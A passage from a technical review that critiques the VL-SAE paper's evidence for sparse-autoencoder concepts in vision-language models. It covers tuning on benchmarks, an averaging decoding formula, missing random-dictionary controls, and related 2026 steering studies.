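On ViT-H/14, a fixed weight gives only a third of the gain. To get the full gain, Shen and colleagues tried weights in steps of 0.1 and kept the best for each dataset, apparently judging by the same benchmark scores they report. If zero is among the candidates, as one of their descriptions implies, this procedure can never lower accuracy, even when the added term is useless. The results have no error bars.

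The gain is also uneven across datasets. On ViT-H/14, accuracy rose by 4.0 points on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, and by 3.2 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Those two datasets account for 62% of the total gain, and accuracy on the other twelve rose by 0.4 points on average. The weight chosen for MNIST was 1.0, the highest tried, for every model. Shen and colleagues attribute the large weights on CIFAR-10 and Caltech101, a set of object photographs, to a close match between their classes and VL-SAE's training data. That explanation seems to fit handwritten digits less well.

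### Mixing image concepts into LLaVA's text

The other task is to reduce object hallucination, in which a model mentions things that aren't in the picture. In one example, LLaVA describes a kitchen with ovens and stoves but adds a microwave and a refrigerator. The neurons active for the image are linked to ovens and stoves, while those active for the text are linked to microwaves and refrigerators. The text neurons may contribute to the mistake, or they may only reflect words that LLaVA has already written. Lowering the microwave neuron's activation before LLaVA writes "microwave" would show whether the neuron contributes.

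Shen and colleagues instead mix the whole image code into the text code:

new xₜ = (1 − α)xₜ + α A(S(hₜ + βhᵥ))

Here S is VL-SAE's text decoder and A is the auxiliary autoencoder's text decoder, with α at 0.7 and β at 0.9. Since xₜ is an average over the text tokens, they add the difference between the new and old averages to every token. LLaVA then scores the possible next words twice, once with the original tokens and once with the changed ones, and the two sets of scores are combined:

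final score = 0.4 × original + 0.6 × changed

The VL-SAE paper calls this contrastive decoding, which normally subtracts one output from another. Visual contrastive decoding, for example, subtracts the scores a model produces for a distorted copy of the image, to weaken answers that don't depend on seeing the image clearly. The formula in the VL-SAE paper adds the two outputs with positive weights, so it averages them. If the original scores favour "yes" by 0.2 and the changed ones favour "no" by 0.5, the result favours "no" by 0.22. The paper also states that a larger weight amplifies the difference between the outputs, which would be true of subtraction but not of this average. The formula may be a misprint. If it is correct, part of the gain could come from averaging two predictions.

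The main test is POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Its adversarial version asks about absent objects that often accompany the ones shown. F1 combines precision and recall into one score. The two error rates below follow from the reported precision and recall:

| Decoding for LLaVA 1.5 | F1 | "Yes" to an absent object | "No" to a present object |
|---|---|---|---|
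| Regular | 77.16 | 14.7% | 27.9% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 80.13 | 14.0% | 23.8% |
| VL-SAE | 82.29 | 9.0% | 23.8% |

With VL-SAE, LLaVA made fewer false claims that an object was present and missed fewer objects than with regular decoding, so the method doesn't just make it answer "no" more often. VL-SAE's whole advantage over visual contrastive decoding comes from fewer false claims that an object is present. For Qwen-VL, VL-SAE raised the adversarial F1 from 80.49 to 84.23, while visual contrastive decoding reached 82.39. But when the absent objects were chosen at random, the two methods were almost equal, at 84.74 and 84.71.

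Shen and colleagues also tested free descriptions of 500 images. The share of LLaVA's captions with a hallucinated object fell from 53.4% to 47.8%, while captions stayed about as long and mentioned slightly more of the objects that were present. Checking length and objects mentioned is useful because a model could also avoid hallucinations by describing less.

### Would a meaningless dictionary do as well?

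These gains are evidence that VL-SAE is useful, but neither formula uses the labels, so swapping "beach" and "tax return" would leave every score unchanged. A neuron that responds to both dogs and invoices could still help match a dog photograph with the word "dog".

For classification, the sparse codes must add at least some information. If their similarity always rose with the original cosine, adding it to the original score would never change which class scored highest. But the codes could help by giving less weight to irrelevant directions, which doesn't require each neuron to stand for one concept.

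Researchers could test whether the learned concepts explain the gain in accuracy by replacing VL-SAE's encoder weights with random directions, while keeping the same number of active neurons and choosing α in the same way. Similar representations would still tend to activate some of the same neurons, so accuracy could still rise. If it rose as much as before, the learned concepts would not explain the gain. Shuffling the neurons of the text codes alone would instead test whether images and texts need to share neuron positions. Shuffling both codes in the same way would be uninformative, because their cosine similarity would not change.

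The hallucination method depends more on matching concepts, because the text decoder turns neurons active on the image into text content. If a neuron responded to beaches in images but to tax returns in captions, a beach image would push the text toward tax returns. However, the decoding rule could produce some of the improvement without any concepts, because it includes a plausibility constraint with a threshold of 0.8. In its usual form, this constraint removes any word less than 80% as likely as the top word under the original scores.

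Suppose LLaVA gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%. The constraint removes "no" because 40% is below the cutoff of 48% (80% of 60%). Regular decoding that samples from these probabilities answers "no" four times in ten, while the constrained version always answers "yes". When LLaVA's preferred answer is usually right, this reduces both kinds of error, as in the POPE results. With just two plausible answers, the changed scores can reverse LLaVA's preference only when its preferred answer has a probability below about 56%.

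The mixing could also help by strengthening what the text already expresses. If an image and text had identical codes and the decoders were perfect, the formula would make xₜ 1.63 times as long without adding any concept. The following controls would separate these explanations:

| Control | If the gain remains, a likely cause is |
|---|---|
| Set α to 0 but keep the decoding rule | The plausibility constraint |
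| Add the text's own code again instead of the image's | Strengthening of the existing text content |
| Add the code of a different image | A general shift towards visual content |
| Shuffle the neurons of the image code before adding it | Disturbance or averaging, not matching concepts |

Shen and colleagues report none of these controls, and no random or permuted dictionary for either task. They did vary α between 0.5 and 0.9, and the adversarial F1 stayed between 81.92 and 82.29, so careful tuning of α is unlikely to explain the gain. That stability also makes the missing result at α = 0 more important. In their closest control, they fine-tuned OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 on the training data, CC3M. Its mean classification accuracy was 69.7, compared with 69.8 before fine-tuning and 70.4 with VL-SAE, so extra exposure to those images and captions doesn't explain the classification gain.

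### Controlled steering and its failures

Several papers from 2026 use stronger controls, but they mostly test learned directions or a model's own units rather than the neurons of a cross-modal dictionary. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) selects units inside LLaVA 1.5 that seem important for a task and tunes how strongly they act, then does the same with an equal number of random units. The average score over four tasks rose from 0.510 to 0.526 with the selected units and stayed at 0.510 with the random ones. The lack of improvement with random units makes it somewhat less likely that tuning alone explains VL-SAE's gains.

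A random edit can also lower accuracy. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) steers models to follow either the image or their prior knowledge, as instructed. The learned edit raised accuracy from 14.7% to 37.7% on average, but a random edit of the same form and strength lowered it to 5.9%. Comparing the learned edit only with the random one would have exaggerated its benefit, so the unedited model is needed as a baseline too.

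Steering with image and text directions for the same concept can have similar effects even when the angle between the directions is large. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) added emotion vectors derived from text to image tokens in three models. The vectors selectively raised the probability of the matching emotion, with effects close to those of vectors derived from images, although the cosine similarity between the two kinds could be low.

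Transfer between text and images can also be partial. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports directions for formality, motion blur and resolution that worked in both. A direction for English versus Chinese worked in text, but in images it mostly added lettering. Someone who counted any visible change as success might miss that difference.

When a model is changed to reduce hallucinations, the relevant side effect is losing correct answers. *Dr. No* (2026) uses sparse-autoencoder features to make a model decline questions that can't be answered from the image, and weighs those refusals against the correct answers lost on answerable questions. The paper names SAVE, which steers such features to reduce object hallucination, as the closest earlier work.

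The clearest negative result comes from ambiguous drawings. *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (2026) increased the steering strength in steps and limited the rise in the text's perplexity, a measure of how unnatural it is, to 20%. With pictures that can look like a duck or a rabbit, steering towards "rabbit" produced rabbit captions 33.3% of the time within that limit. With drawings that can look like a young or an old woman, no strength produced a caption that clearly gave either reading, even though the vision encoder showed signs of both readings for seven of the eight drawings. Steering did change how the captions described hair, hats and lighting, so it affected the language model, but not in the predicted way.
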